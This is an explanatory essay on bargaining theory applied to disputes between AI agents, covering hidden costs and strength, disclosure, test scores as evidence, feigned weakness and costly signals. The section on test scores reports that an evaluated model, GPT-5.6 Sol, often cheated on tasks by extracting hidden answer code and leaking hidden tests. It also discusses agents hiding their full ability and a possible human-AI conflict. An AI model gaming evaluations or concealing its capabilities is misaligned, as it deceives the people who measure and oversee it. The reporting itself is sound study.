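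5. Adding these together, 1 is at least q1 + q2 − c1 − c2. The costs c1 + c2 must therefore be at least q1 + q2 − 1, which contradicts the assumption that they are lower.

The first three steps work equally well when agents hide their costs, but step 4 differs. If both agents know p, the most resolved version of agent 1 needs p − c1 and the most resolved version of agent 2 needs 1 − p − c2. Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, these demands never exceed the prize, however low the costs. When agents hide their strength instead, the strongest versions' chances of winning add up to more than 1, so their demands fit within the prize only if the costs of a contest are large enough.

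Contests can be rare even when the theorem rules out a guarantee of peace. Suppose agent 1 has only a 10% chance of being strong. Agent 2 then expects to win 66% of the time, and the costs would have to add up to 0.36 for peace to be guaranteed, which is a harder condition to meet than before. Yet a procedure in which the agents settled whenever agent 1 was weak and fought whenever it was strong would end in a contest only 10% of the time.

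Fey and Ramsay also show that, as long as extra strength always improves the odds of winning, the weakest types never fight in any procedure, those in the middle sometimes do and the strongest always do, although any of these groups may be empty. As with hidden costs, stronger types can expect to do better than weaker ones only if there is some risk of a contest.

Fey and Ramsay use this result to simplify a proof by Smith (1998). In Smith's model, a leader promises to defend an ally, an aggressor decides whether to attack, and the leader's own citizens later decide whether to keep the leader. Smith needed several intermediate results to prove that the promise can carry information only if war is possible, while Fey and Ramsay prove it in a paragraph. If there is never a war, every type of leader must do equally well, so all types must have the same chance of losing office. An informative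 promise would let the citizens remove the less competent types, so the promise must carry no information.

### Higher costs, subsidies and penalties

If the costs add up to at least q1 + q2 − 1, an arbitrator can guarantee peace even when strength is secret by awarding agent 1 a share of q1 − c1, whatever it reports, and agent 2 the rest. Suppose a lawsuit costs each agent 0.10 instead of 0.05. A strong agent 1 then needs 0.60 and agent 2 needs 0.40, so a fixed split of 0.60 to 0.40 is just enough for both.

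Other procedures may still fail at the same costs. In a model by Reed (2003), the side that doesn't know the odds makes a single offer. Fey and Ramsay work out the case in which all odds within some range are equally likely. If agent 1's chance of winning lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, a peaceful procedure exists once the costs total 0.2, but agent 2's best single offer avoids all risk of a contest only once the costs total 0.4. When the costs fall between those figures, the choice of procedure determines whether there is any risk of a contest.

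Lower contest costs therefore make hidden strength more dangerous. If AI agents learn to litigate or sabotage at a fraction of today's cost, the cost of some contests may fall below the threshold needed for a fixed award to guarantee peace. Hidden costs don't create this problem, since an award of p keeps the peace however low the costs fall.

An outside party can also close the gap by adding to the prize. In the example with costs of 0.05 each, strong agent 1 and agent 2 need 1.10 between them to settle, so a subsidy of 0.10 is enough. A data-centre operator might offer the firms an extra tenth of the computing time on condition that they settle. Fey and Ramsay warn that when contests have low costs and strengths vary widely, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

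In their 2009 paper, Fey and Ramsay prove that it doesn't help for the arbitrator to destroy part of the award whenever agent 1 claims to be strong. The penalty is meant to stop a weak agent 1 from pretending, but a peaceful settlement is worth as much to a weak agent as to a strong one, so the penalty would deter honest claims of strength as much as false ones. It would also shrink the pool, which is already too small to meet the agents' demands.

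### Who chooses the procedure

Fey and Ramsay call uncertainty about costs "relatively benign" in peace negotiations, meaning that a peaceful procedure exists. Agents may still not use it. In the example where agent 1 hides its cost, arbitration gives agent 2 half the pool. If agent 2 can make a final offer instead, it faces agent 1's choice from the opening example with the roles reversed. It can keep 0.55 for certain by offering 0.45, but offering 0.25 brings it 0.60 on average, with a one-in-two risk of a lawsuit.

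*Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (Leventoğlu 2022), a later version of the paper on crisis bargaining without mediation, studies what happens when one side can set the rules alone. In its example, each side has an even chance of winning a prize of 20 units. A peaceful procedure would give each side 10, but the side setting the rules can get 11 on average by making a low offer that only a high-cost opponent accepts, so it prefers to risk war. It chooses peace only if it thinks a resolved opponent is likely enough. With the computing pool's numbers, that means a chance of at least two thirds, as in the opening example.

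Hidden strength produces a similar gamble when the uninformed agent sets the rules. Agent 2 could guarantee peace by offering agent 1 0.65, which even a strong agent 1 would accept, and keeping 0.35. If it offers 0.25 instead, a weak agent 1 accepts and agent 2 keeps 0.75, while a strong agent 1 goes to court and leaves agent 2 with an expected 0.25. When the two types are equally likely, the lower offer gives agent 2 an average of 0.50, so it again accepts a one-in-two risk of court. Agent 2 prefers the safe offer only when the chance that agent 1 is strong exceeds 0.8. A neutral arbitrator could guarantee peace once that chance reached 0.75, because agent 2 would then expect only 0.35 from court. Between 0.75 and 0.8, an arbitrator could therefore guarantee peace, but agent 2 would still make the lower offer if it set the rules.

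The result changes again if the agent with the hidden strength sets the rules, because its choice of rules can reveal how strong it is. Leventoğlu finds that when strong types are uncommon, the strong agent sets itself apart by accepting a risk of a contest. In the example, a weak agent 1 demands 0.35 and agent 2 accepts. A strong agent 1 demands 0.75, and agent 2 takes it to court 80% of the time. Agent 2 is willing to do this because it gets 0.25 either way. A weak agent 1 that copied the high demand would get

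0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35

which is no more than it gets by being honest. Since half of all agents are strong, the overall chance of a contest is 40%, compared with 50% when agent 2 sets the rules.

If the chance that agent 1 is strong is at least 0.8, the strong and weak versions of agent 1 both do better by making the same moderate demand, which agent 2 accepts without learning which version it faces. A strong agent 1 gives up a little because agent 2 allows for the possibility that agent 1 is weak, but it does not have to take a loss to prove that it is strong. Leventoğlu shows that when agents hide only their costs, it makes no difference whether the agent that sets the rules has a secret cost of its own, because revealing that cost would not change which offers the other side accepts.

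Between AI agents, whoever writes the protocol for exchanging offers may hold this power over the bargaining rules. A firm that runs a marketplace and also trades in it could build in a final-offer rule that favours its own agents. Most disputes probably fall somewhere between that case and one with a neutral arbitrator, and Leventoğlu's results cover only the extreme in which one side fully controls the rules.

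### Testing the assumptions

The peaceful award for hidden costs depends on everyone knowing p, at least approximately. If each agent's cost is at least 0.05 and the true odds are even, any award between 0.45 and 0.55 keeps the peace, so an arbitrator can misjudge the odds by up to 0.05. If costs might be close to zero, the award has to be almost exact. This is a demanding condition for AI agents, whose abilities can change with each new model. If agent 1 knows more about the odds than agent 2, hiding its costs as well doesn't make peace easier. The award would still have to satisfy a strong agent 1 that might also have low legal costs, and such an agent would again demand 0.65.

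A second assumption is that the agents' secrets are independent, which is doubtful for two agents built on the same language model. Correlated costs do no harm when both agents know p, since every type still does better with half the pool than in court. Correlation matters more when the agents are uncertain about their payoffs in general. In their 2009 paper, Fey and Ramsay assume that each agent privately knows what a contest is worth to it, and that all pairs of payoffs adding up to less than 1 are equally likely. An agent that expects a lot from a contest can then infer that its rival expects little. They prove that no procedure can guarantee peace in this case, even one that is allowed to waste part of the prize.

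Peace is harder to guarantee because an agent risks too little by exaggerating. Suppose a contest is worth 0.4 of the prize to an agent, but it claims 0.6. If the two agents' claims add up to no more than the prize, the agent gets a better settlement. If they add up to more, there is a contest, and the agent gets the 0.4 it would have had anyway. To keep such an agent honest, a peaceful procedure must give it at least 0.7 on average, halfway between its contest value and the whole prize. The same holds for every type, and the shares that two agents must receive add up, on average across all pairs of types, to four thirds of the prize.

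An enforcer changes this result. Suppose each agent can refuse to take part in the procedure, but cannot fight once it has joined. A mediator can then give each agent whatever it claims a contest is worth to it, and impose a penalty equal to the whole prize on both if their claims add up to 1 or more, which honest claims never do. An agent with a true payoff of 0.4 that claims 0.6 now gets about 0.27 on average, so it does better by telling the truth. Since honest agents receive only what a contest would have been worth to them, the mediator can keep everything that peace saves, or give it all to one side. Fey and Ramsay conclude that a mediator needs a credible threat of punishment more than it needs to be impartial.

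Enforcement of this kind works because each agent's claim can be checked against the other's. In the example where only agent 1 knows its strength, its claim can't be checked this way. A strong agent 1 would not join for less than 0.65, and agent 2 would not join for less than 0.45, so even a court that enforced every award could not guarantee peace. To guarantee it, the firms would have to sign before agent 1 knew how strong its case was.

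The third assumption is the common prior. When the agents' secrets are independent, the proof still holds if their priors differ somewhat, because it uses only what each agent believes about the other's type. But the agents must agree on the odds that any pair of strengths implies. If each side of an evenly matched lawsuit thought it was the favourite, there might be no award that both would accept, even with nothing hidden. Political scientists have disputed whether models of war should start from shared beliefs. Fey and Ramsay (2006) discussed the question in *The Common Priors Assumption*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and the same issue included a paper by Smith and Stam on divergent beliefs.

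Finally, the theorems treat a contest as a single gamble that ends the dispute. Real contests often pause for more talks, and most of a lawsuit's cost may come before any verdict. To cover fighting in several rounds, Fey and Ramsay count a dispute as a war only if it ends in a decisive victory. Any other ending counts as a peaceful settlement, even if the sides fought for some time first. So if two firms sued each other, paid lawyers for a year and settled the day before the verdict, their dispute would count as a peaceful settlement.

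## How far a demonstration can prove capability

The arbitrator could not guarantee peace between the two firms because its only evidence of agent 1's strength was agent 1's own claim. Agent 2 would learn more from a demonstration it could check. Suppose the contest is sabotage instead of a lawsuit, and agent 2 sets up a copy of its own servers and invites agent 1 to break in. If agent 1 lacks the skill, it can't break in, however much it is willing to spend.

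A weak agent could send a costly signal, such as hiring an expensive legal team before talks begin, but it would lose by doing so. Agent 2 therefore has to guess what agent 1 would find worth paying for. It doesn't have to guess this when it watches a break-in, because a weak agent would fail at the break-in however much it was willing to spend.

A demonstration is imperfect evidence because a weak agent can succeed by luck and a strong one can fail. Suppose a strong agent 1 breaks in 80% of the time and a weak one 5% of the time, and agent 2 initially considers the two equally likely. After a success, the probability that agent 1 is strong rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. After a failure, it falls to 17%. If agent 1 had only claimed to be strong, the probability would have stayed at 50%, because a weak agent would make the same claim.

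### Why silence gives weak agents away

Agent 1 can also decline the invitation, and agent 2 then has to decide what the refusal means. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each found that, under certain conditions, refusing to demonstrate reveals as much as a full demonstration, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose agent 1's chance of winning is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely, and only agent 1 knows which. Agent 1 can prove its exact chance without losing anything. Agent 2 offers agent 1 a share of the pool equal to agent 2's estimate of that chance, and agent 1 either accepts or fights, which lowers its payoff by 0.05.

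1. If no version of agent 1 discloses anything, agent 2 estimates 0.5 and offers half the pool. The strongest version would refuse and expect 0.65 from fighting. If it proves its strength, it gets 0.7, so it discloses.
2. A silent agent 1 must now have a chance of 0.3 or 0.5, which averages 0.4. The middle version would refuse an offer of 0.4 and expect 0.45 from fighting. By disclosing it gets 0.5, so it discloses too.
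3. A silent agent 1 must now have a chance of 0.3. The weakest version gets 0.3 whether it discloses or not.

No dispute ends in a contest, and agent 2 knows the strength of every version of agent 1, including the one that showed nothing. When agent 1's claims could not be checked, no procedure could guarantee peace because the costs of 0.05 each were too low. Proof makes that guarantee possible because the strong version can get 0.7 without the weak version getting it too.

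The argument depends on several assumptions. Agent 2 must know that agent 1 has proof to show, and agent 1 must lose nothing by showing it. Agent 1 must know its own strength, which AI agents sometimes misjudge, and must benefit from agent 2 knowing it. The proof must also measure agent 1's chance of winning this particular contest.

### When a strong agent stays silent

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists the known exceptions to unravelling. One arises when the other side can't be sure that any proof exists. Suppose agent 1 has results it can show only half the time, whatever its strength. The strong and middle versions disclose when they can, but a silent agent may now be a strong one without proof. Agent 2's estimate for a silent agent 1 is then 0.45 instead of 0.3. A strong agent 1 without proof refuses an offer of 0.45 and fights,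 which happens in one dispute out of six.

An AI agent's owner may well have test results that it cannot publish. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. A test result may therefore be missing because of a contract rather than a weakness in the agent.

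Disclosure can also use up more than it gains. In the example, agent 1 gains only 0.05 of the pool by proving its strength, which is what it saves by not fighting. If the demonstration uses up 0.06, the strongest version of agent 1 would rather fight than prove its strength.

If agent 2 can make a final offer, agent 1 may gain nothing by proving its capability, even when the proof takes no resources. Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.15, so the three versions of agent 1 expect 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55 from a fight. If agent 2 doesn't know which version it faces, its best offer is 0.35. The weak and middle versions accept, and the strong one fights and expects 0.55. If the strong version had proved its strength, agent 2 would have offered it only 0.55. The strong version therefore gains nothing by disclosing, and it would stay silent if disclosure reduced its payoff even slightly.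 A third of disputes would then end in a fight that a demonstration could have prevented.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies bargainers who would get no more than they could by walking away if the other side knew everything, and who therefore want to keep some information private. It finds that, in some equilibria, having hard evidence to disclose can leave such a bargainer worse off than having none. So unravelling depends on who sets the terms, and a strong agent has most reason to prove its strength when it can expect a share of what is saved by avoiding conflict.

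### What a test score leaves open

A successful break-in gives only a lower bound on agent 1's skill, since agent 1 might also be able to break into much better-defended systems. A lower bound is enough for unravelling as long as strong agents want to be recognized as strong. If agent 1 then passes a moderately hard test and skips a very hard one, agent 2 can infer that it would have failed the very hard one. That inference fails if some strong agents prefer to hide their full ability. Suppose agents with a 0.7 chance of winning and agents with a 0.5 chance are equally common, and half of the stronger agents show only what the weaker ones could do. A moderate performance then implies an average chance of 0.57, and agent 2 can't tell which kind of agent gave it.

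Low scores are even harder to interpret, since a model can score below its ability, sometimes because of the test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. The official test program discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The program also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

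OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found an even larger gap when it tested OpenAI's next flagship model in September 2026. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, called the provider adapter, it uses the memory features OpenAI built for it.

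| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

ARC Prize says the two set-ups measure different things. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, which allows a fair comparison. The other measures what a model can do with its developer's tools. An agent about to face Astra in a contest should probably care more about the second, since Astra's owner is unlikely to enter it without its memory. But a score of 99.9% leaves the test almost no room to detect greater ability, and two agents that both scored 99% could still differ greatly in strength.

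Demonstrations on this scale are also expensive. If the computing pool is worth $1 million and a contest would cost each firm $50,000, the most expensive run in the table would cost nearly as much as agent 1 could save by proving its strength. Higher spending did not lead to better scores here, though, and the cheaper set-up did better at every level of effort.

An agent's owner will naturally quote the better result. OpenAI gave the 99.9% on its launch page for Astra. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that circulated set this figure against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW itself had repeated it. But the 7.8% came from the standard set-up, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Both numbers were accurate, so a rival that checked each one separately would have found nothing wrong.

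In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the capability estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

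METR considers none of these a robust measurement, although it had access to the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. It saw a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. METR's range was also wide for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, running from 75 to 350 minutes with a central estimate of 162 minutes.

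Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. The higher figure would put Sol far ahead of Opus, so an agent built on Sol and one built on Opus might disagree about which was stronger even if both had read the same report.

The right scoring rule depends on the contest. If two agents were competing to write working software for customers, finding the hidden answer would not help, and METR's usual rule would be the better guide. If they were trying to sabotage each other's systems, some of the cheating would count as skill. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and extracting protected information is much of what a saboteur does.

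An agent that controls the testing can also control what the other side sees. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who starts out uninformed and privately chooses which experiments to run. This sender can mislead both through what it looks for and through what it reports. For example, the weak agent 1 breaks into a server on only 5% of attempts, but if it tries 20 times in private, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once and can show agent 2 a recording of that success. A strong agent would almost always have a recording too, so seeing the recording raises the probability that agent 1 is strong from 50% to only 61%. If agent 2 instead watches a single attempt and it succeeds, the probability rises to 94%. Agent 2 therefore learns more if it sets the task itself and counts the tries.

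Even a perfect measurement of agent 1 would not reveal the odds of a contest, because winning also depends on the opponent. In one common formula, each side's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined effort. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) uses it for the effort two states put into a war, but it works for strength too. Suppose agent 1 proves that its strength is 3. If agent 2's strength is 1, agent 1 wins 75% of the time, and if agent 2's strength is 3, agent 1 wins half the time. Agent 2 can now work out the odds but agent 1 can't, which gives agent 2 a reason to exaggerate its strength. Both sides have to demonstrate their strength before both know the odds.

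Finally, the contest may not resemble the test. ARC Prize says its games are deterministic and closed-ended, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. A lawsuit or an attack on a defended network involves an opponent who adapts, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure how a model copes with that.

### Whether hard-to-measure rivals disagree

Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a conflict between them. He says nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test score into a chance of victory. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and a conflict might take place largely online, where there is little history to learn from. AI systems are also hard to interpret, behave unpredictably in new settings, and may make decisions in nanoseconds.

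The 2026 test results support his point about measurement. But he also raises the main objection, that two sides can find the odds hard to estimate without disagreeing about them. If humans and an AI system weighted METR's three figures the same way, they would reach the same uncertain estimate and could bargain over it. When its figures diverged, METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's capabilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond the state of the art. An opponent with the same evidence could have reached the same conclusion.

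Small disagreements also don't prevent a deal. In Goldstein's model, where war destroys a fifth of the resources, a deal remains possible until the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.25. The two firms can disagree less, because their contest costs only 0.05 each. Suppose agent 1 runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, trusts the highest of METR's figures and puts its own chance at 0.7. Agent 2 runs on Claude Opus 4.6, trusts the lowest and puts its own chance at 0.5. Their estimates add up to 1.2, so together they expect 1.10 times the pool after costs, and no settlement satisfies both.

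One of Goldstein's three reasons to expect disagreement on this scale is that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence with very different methods. This is plausible, but he does not show that the difference would be large, or that it would make both sides optimistic. If it made both pessimistic, it would widen the range of possible deals.

Another argument is that many humans may refuse to believe that AI systems could be more than obedient tools, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. In his model, this would rule out a deal with any AI that put its own chance of victory above 25%. The argument is strong if the people in charge really think this way, but it doesn't depend on capabilities being hard to measure, since people this confident would probably ignore good measurements too.

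His remaining reason is that both sides will bluff, and that bluffs may have more effect when there is already so much uncertainty. In Fearon's model, though, a rival learns nothing from such claims, no matter how uncertain it is. Greater uncertainty makes bluffing more effective only against an opponent that partly believes what it hears.

Goldstein's argument holds up better if it relies on private information. If the AI knows its own strength and humans can't measure it, a wider range of possible strengths can make peace harder to guarantee. When one side's chance of winning was secretly 0.3 or 0.7, the costs of a contest had to total at least 0.2 before any procedure could guarantee peace. If the two equally likely chances were 0.1 and 0.9 instead, Fey and Ramsay's condition would require costs of at least 0.4. Poor measurement can therefore have this effect without any difference in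 methods, as long as one side knows more than the other.

### Strong agents that prefer to look weak

A strong agent may also hide its strength to win. Slantchev's example is the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China threatened to intervene if American forces entered North Korea. American leaders, who were deciding whether to send them, found few signs that the threat was serious. China had not mobilised its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids, and it seemed to have sent only token forces across the border. In late November, the American command still put the Chinese force at no more than about 70,000, but China had moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. They marched by night and hid by day, and officers had the authority to shoot any soldier who broke cover. On 24 November, United Nations forces began an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas, and a mass Chinese counterattack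 defeated it.

The Americans reasoned, much as in the unravelling argument, that China would have shown its strength if it had been ready to fight, so it was not ready. But a visible build-up would have exposed Chinese troops to air attack before they reached the front and might have led the Americans to prepare a stronger offensive. Showing strength could have prevented the war, but it would have made it harder for China to win if war came anyway.

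Slantchev models this dilemma by letting the uninformed side prepare after bargaining breaks down. Suppose agent 1 plans to attack agent 2's servers. If agent 2 does nothing, a strong agent 1 wins 60% of the time and a weak one 30%. Agent 2 can instead spend 10% of the pool checking its systems for flaws, which cuts these chances to 40% and 25%. The check is worthwhile against a strong agent 1 but not a weak one, so agent 2 will do it if it thinks the chance that agent 1 is strong is more than one third.

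Agent 1 makes one demand, and agent 2 accepts it or fights. Assume that the two versions of agent 1 are equally likely and that fighting costs each side 0.05. In one equilibrium, a weak agent 1 always demands 0.45 of the pool, and agent 2 accepts. A strong agent 1 demands 0.55 half the time. This reveals its strength, and agent 2 responds by fighting half the time, with its systems checked. The strong agent's average payoff is then

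0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.45

which is the same as it gets from the modest demand. So the other half of the time, it demands 0.45 and passes for weak.

Slantchev finds that agent 1 feigns weakness less often when surprise is worth more to it, because agent 2 then needs less suspicion to run a check. If the check would cut a strong agent's chances to 30% instead of 40%, agent 2 would run it even if it saw only a 20% chance that agent 1 was strong. A strong agent 1 would then feign weakness only a quarter of the time.

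Feigned weakness does not always make a contest more likely. In the example, 12.5% of disputes end in a contest. If strong agents always revealed themselves, agent 2 would concede only 0.35 to a weak agent 1. Weak agents would then have more reason to pretend to be strong, and agent 2 would have to fight the demand of 0.55 at least 57% of the time to deter them, so at least 29% of disputes would end in a contest.

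The danger is greater when a strong agent would do better by fighting, even against a prepared rival, than by accepting the modest settlement. It then makes the modest demand partly in the hope that its rival will refuse and fight unprepared, which Slantchev describes as luring the opponent into war. He adds that an agent that has encouraged its rival's confidence can't treat that confidence as a sign of real strength, so it may dismiss a warning it should heed.

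The Korean case fits Slantchev's model only loosely. American officials doubted China's willingness to fight as well as its strength, and Slantchev concedes that by the time Mao decided to intervene, Chinese threats alone might no longer have deterred the United States. But his main conclusion does not depend on the case. A strong agent may have good reason not to reveal a strength that a rival could then prepare against. This applies to a lawyer with a surprise witness and to a hacker who has found a flaw no one else knows about. AI agents could clearly be in the hacker's position.

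### Showing the odds without the secret

The hacker in that position wants to keep the flaw itself secret, not the fact that it would probably win. If agent 1 could prove its odds without revealing the flaw, it could settle on good terms and still keep its advantage in case talks failed. But a demonstration often reveals both.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example of this problem. Country 2's army is either strong or weak, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors from country 1 could verify the army's strength, but they would also learn where the weak point was. Suppose a strong country 2 wins 70% of the time and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. If country 1 attacks the weak point, it gains 0.10 and country 2 loses 0.20, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.15. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.025 on average, but it would attack after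 an inspection.

A strong country 2 expects 0.65 from war. After an inspection, country 1 would concede at most 0.75, and the attack would reduce that to 0.55, so a strong country 2 refuses to admit inspectors. If the probability that country 2 is strong is also low enough, country 1 makes a low offer, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong, even though it could have proved its strength at any time.

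Country 2 would let inspectors in if country 1 could bind itself not to use what the inspectors learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give each side a device that can make its actions and disclosures depend on the other side's device. Country 2 reveals its secret only if country 1's device rules out the attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if both sides have such devices, every efficient outcome can arise in equilibrium as long as each side expects at least what it could secure by refusing to take part. Because the disclosures are verifiable, a weak type can't get a strong type's settlement, so the requirement in Fey and Ramsay's theorem that no type gain by lying no longer applies.

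They also show how two computer programs that can read each other's code could play the part of these devices. Each program discloses its secret and accepts the agreed split only if it determines that the other would do the same. To keep the programs from simulating each other forever, each skips this check with a small probability ε, and a shared random signal makes both skip it together. A program that cheats can gain from this, but never more than about 2% of the largest payoff in the game if ε is 1%.

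An agent that shares its code may also give away its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code that holds private information. They also propose that the agents put copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other fully but send out only what both had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Two agents could use such a box to learn the odds of a contest without either learning the other's plan of attack.

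DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and commitment power this requires. An agent would have to prove that the code it shared governs its behaviour. A neural network's commitments may also be encoded in its parameters, where a separately trained agent could not read them unless the developers had cooperated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

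Using a trusted evaluator is a simpler way to reveal the odds and keep the secret. Agent 2 could give a tester a copy of its servers, agent 1 could attack them in private, and the tester could report only whether the attack succeeded. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol worked partly this way, since METR saw confidential material and published its conclusions. The two firms would still have to agree beforehand on how many attempts to allow, which tools agent 1 could use and what counts as cheating.

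## Why willingness to fight is harder to prove

A tester could watch agent 1 attack a copy of agent 2's servers and report whether the attack worked. Breaking into the copy takes the same skill as breaking into the real servers. The tester would find it much harder to report how many months of legal bills agent 1's firm would pay before giving up, because the firm only pays those bills in a real lawsuit.

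Agent 1 gains if agent 2 believes it is resolved, whether or not it is, so a claim alone proves nothing. A weak agent fails at the break-in, but an agent with little resolve can send a threatening letter, hire lawyers and file the first papers just as well as a resolved one. Agent 2 therefore has to judge resolve from agent 1's choices, by asking whether an unresolved agent would have found the same choices worthwhile.

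Resolve also concerns how long agent 1 would keep fighting if talks failed, and that fight has not happened yet. Agent 1 could prove its resolve most directly by letting the talks fail and fighting until agent 2 was convinced, but that would spend the money a settlement would have saved.

Past conduct is the natural substitute for direct proof, but an agent's behaviour when little is at stake may be a poor guide to its behaviour when a lot is. A firm that paid $5,000 to sue over a $100,000 claim accepted a relative cost of 0.05. The same firm might refuse to pay $250,000 to sue over a pool worth $1 million, a relative cost of 0.25. Another firm might let small claims go because pursuing them wastes its managers' time, yet fight hard for the servers it depends on.

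Resolve can also change without anyone outside noticing. A firm may cancel the product launch that made the pool valuable, or a new finance director may refuse to fund lawsuits that the old one would have paid for. Skill changes too, but a rival can often see the cause, such as the release of a new model.

### What a signal has to cost

Suppose again that agent 1's legal cost is either 0.05 (the resolved type) or 0.25 (the unresolved type), and that only agent 1 knows which. Agent 2's cost is 0.05, and both know that p is 0.5. This time neither side can make a final offer. They split the saving from avoiding court evenly, based on what agent 2 believes about agent 1's cost.

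If agent 2 believes agent 1 is resolved, it expects agent 1 to accept anything above 0.45, so the bargaining range runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and agent 1 gets 0.50. If agent 2 believes agent 1 is unresolved, the range runs from 0.25 to 0.55, and agent 2 offers 0.40. An unresolved agent 1 accepts this offer, but a resolved one refuses and goes to court because court is worth 0.45 to it.

Convincing agent 2 that it is resolved is therefore worth 0.10 to an unresolved agent 1 but only 0.05 to a resolved one. The table shows what each type would get from several possible signals if agent 2 took them as proof of resolve.

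| What agent 1 does | Payoff if resolved | Payoff if unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, so agent 2 assumes it is unresolved | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Claims to be resolved | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spends 0.05 of the pool's value on a show of determination | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Spends 0.10 of the pool's value on a show of determination | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Posts a large bond that it forfeits if it settles for less than half | 0.50 | 0.50 |
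| Takes a step with a 40% chance of setting off the lawsuit | 0.48 | 0.40 |

A signal proves resolve only if a resolved agent does better by sending it than by doing nothing, and an unresolved agent does not. A claim that either agent can make without losing anything fails this test because both would make it. Economists call such claims cheap talk.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that leaders might use. They can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by creating a penalty they will suffer if they later fail to carry out a threat.

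A sunk payment can't separate the types in this example. The resolved type would pay at most 0.05, which is all it gains, while the unresolved type would pay up to 0.10, so any payment large enough to deter the unresolved type would also deter the resolved type. The resolved type gains less because it has a better alternative in court. Fighting small disputes to look tough fails for the same reason. If each one costs agent 1 the equivalent of 0.02 of the pool, an unresolved agent could fight four and still come out ahead, while a resolved agent would stop at two.

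This result changes if agent 1 is hiding what the pool is worth to it instead of what a lawsuit would cost. Suppose a lawsuit costs $50,000, and the pool is worth $1 million to the resolved type and $200,000 to the unresolved type. Their relative costs are still 0.05 and 0.25, but convincing agent 2 is worth $50,000 to the resolved type (5% of $1 million) and only $20,000 to the unresolved type (10% of $200,000). Only the resolved type would gain by spending $30,000 to convince agent 2, so visibly spending that much proves that agent 1 is resolved. Agent 2 makes the same demands whether the value or the cost is unknown, but the two cases differ when agent 1 can spend money on a signal. Fearon's article is about how states communicate their interests, which is closer to the case of an unknown value.

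Some spending also makes fighting cheaper. If an unresolved agent 1 pays 0.20 of its 0.25 legal bill in advance, a lawsuit would cost it only 0.05 more, so it becomes as willing to sue as the resolved type. It then gets 0.50 in the settlement, but the advance payment reduces this to 0.30, less than the 0.40 it would have had by admitting weakness.

A penalty for backing down works differently. Suppose agent 1 deposits 0.25 of the pool's value with a third party and loses the deposit if it settles for less than half. Even the unresolved type would now rather sue than accept 0.45, because losing the deposit would leave it with only 0.20, and a lawsuit is worth 0.25. Agent 2 can see this, so it concedes half and keeps 0.50, more than the 0.45 it expects from court. Agent 2 still doesn't know agent 1's legal costs, but it no longer needs to, because the deposit makes both types behave the same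 way. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that states could tie their hands in this way. Reiter (2025), in the book chapter *Introduction*, describes the idea as an answer to a central problem of American foreign policy after 1945, which was how to threaten war credibly in defence of interests around the world. An agent that ties its hands may have to carry out a threat it made only for effect. If agent 2 has posted a bond of its own and can't concede half, an unresolved agent 1 ends up in court with 0.25 when it could have had 0.40.

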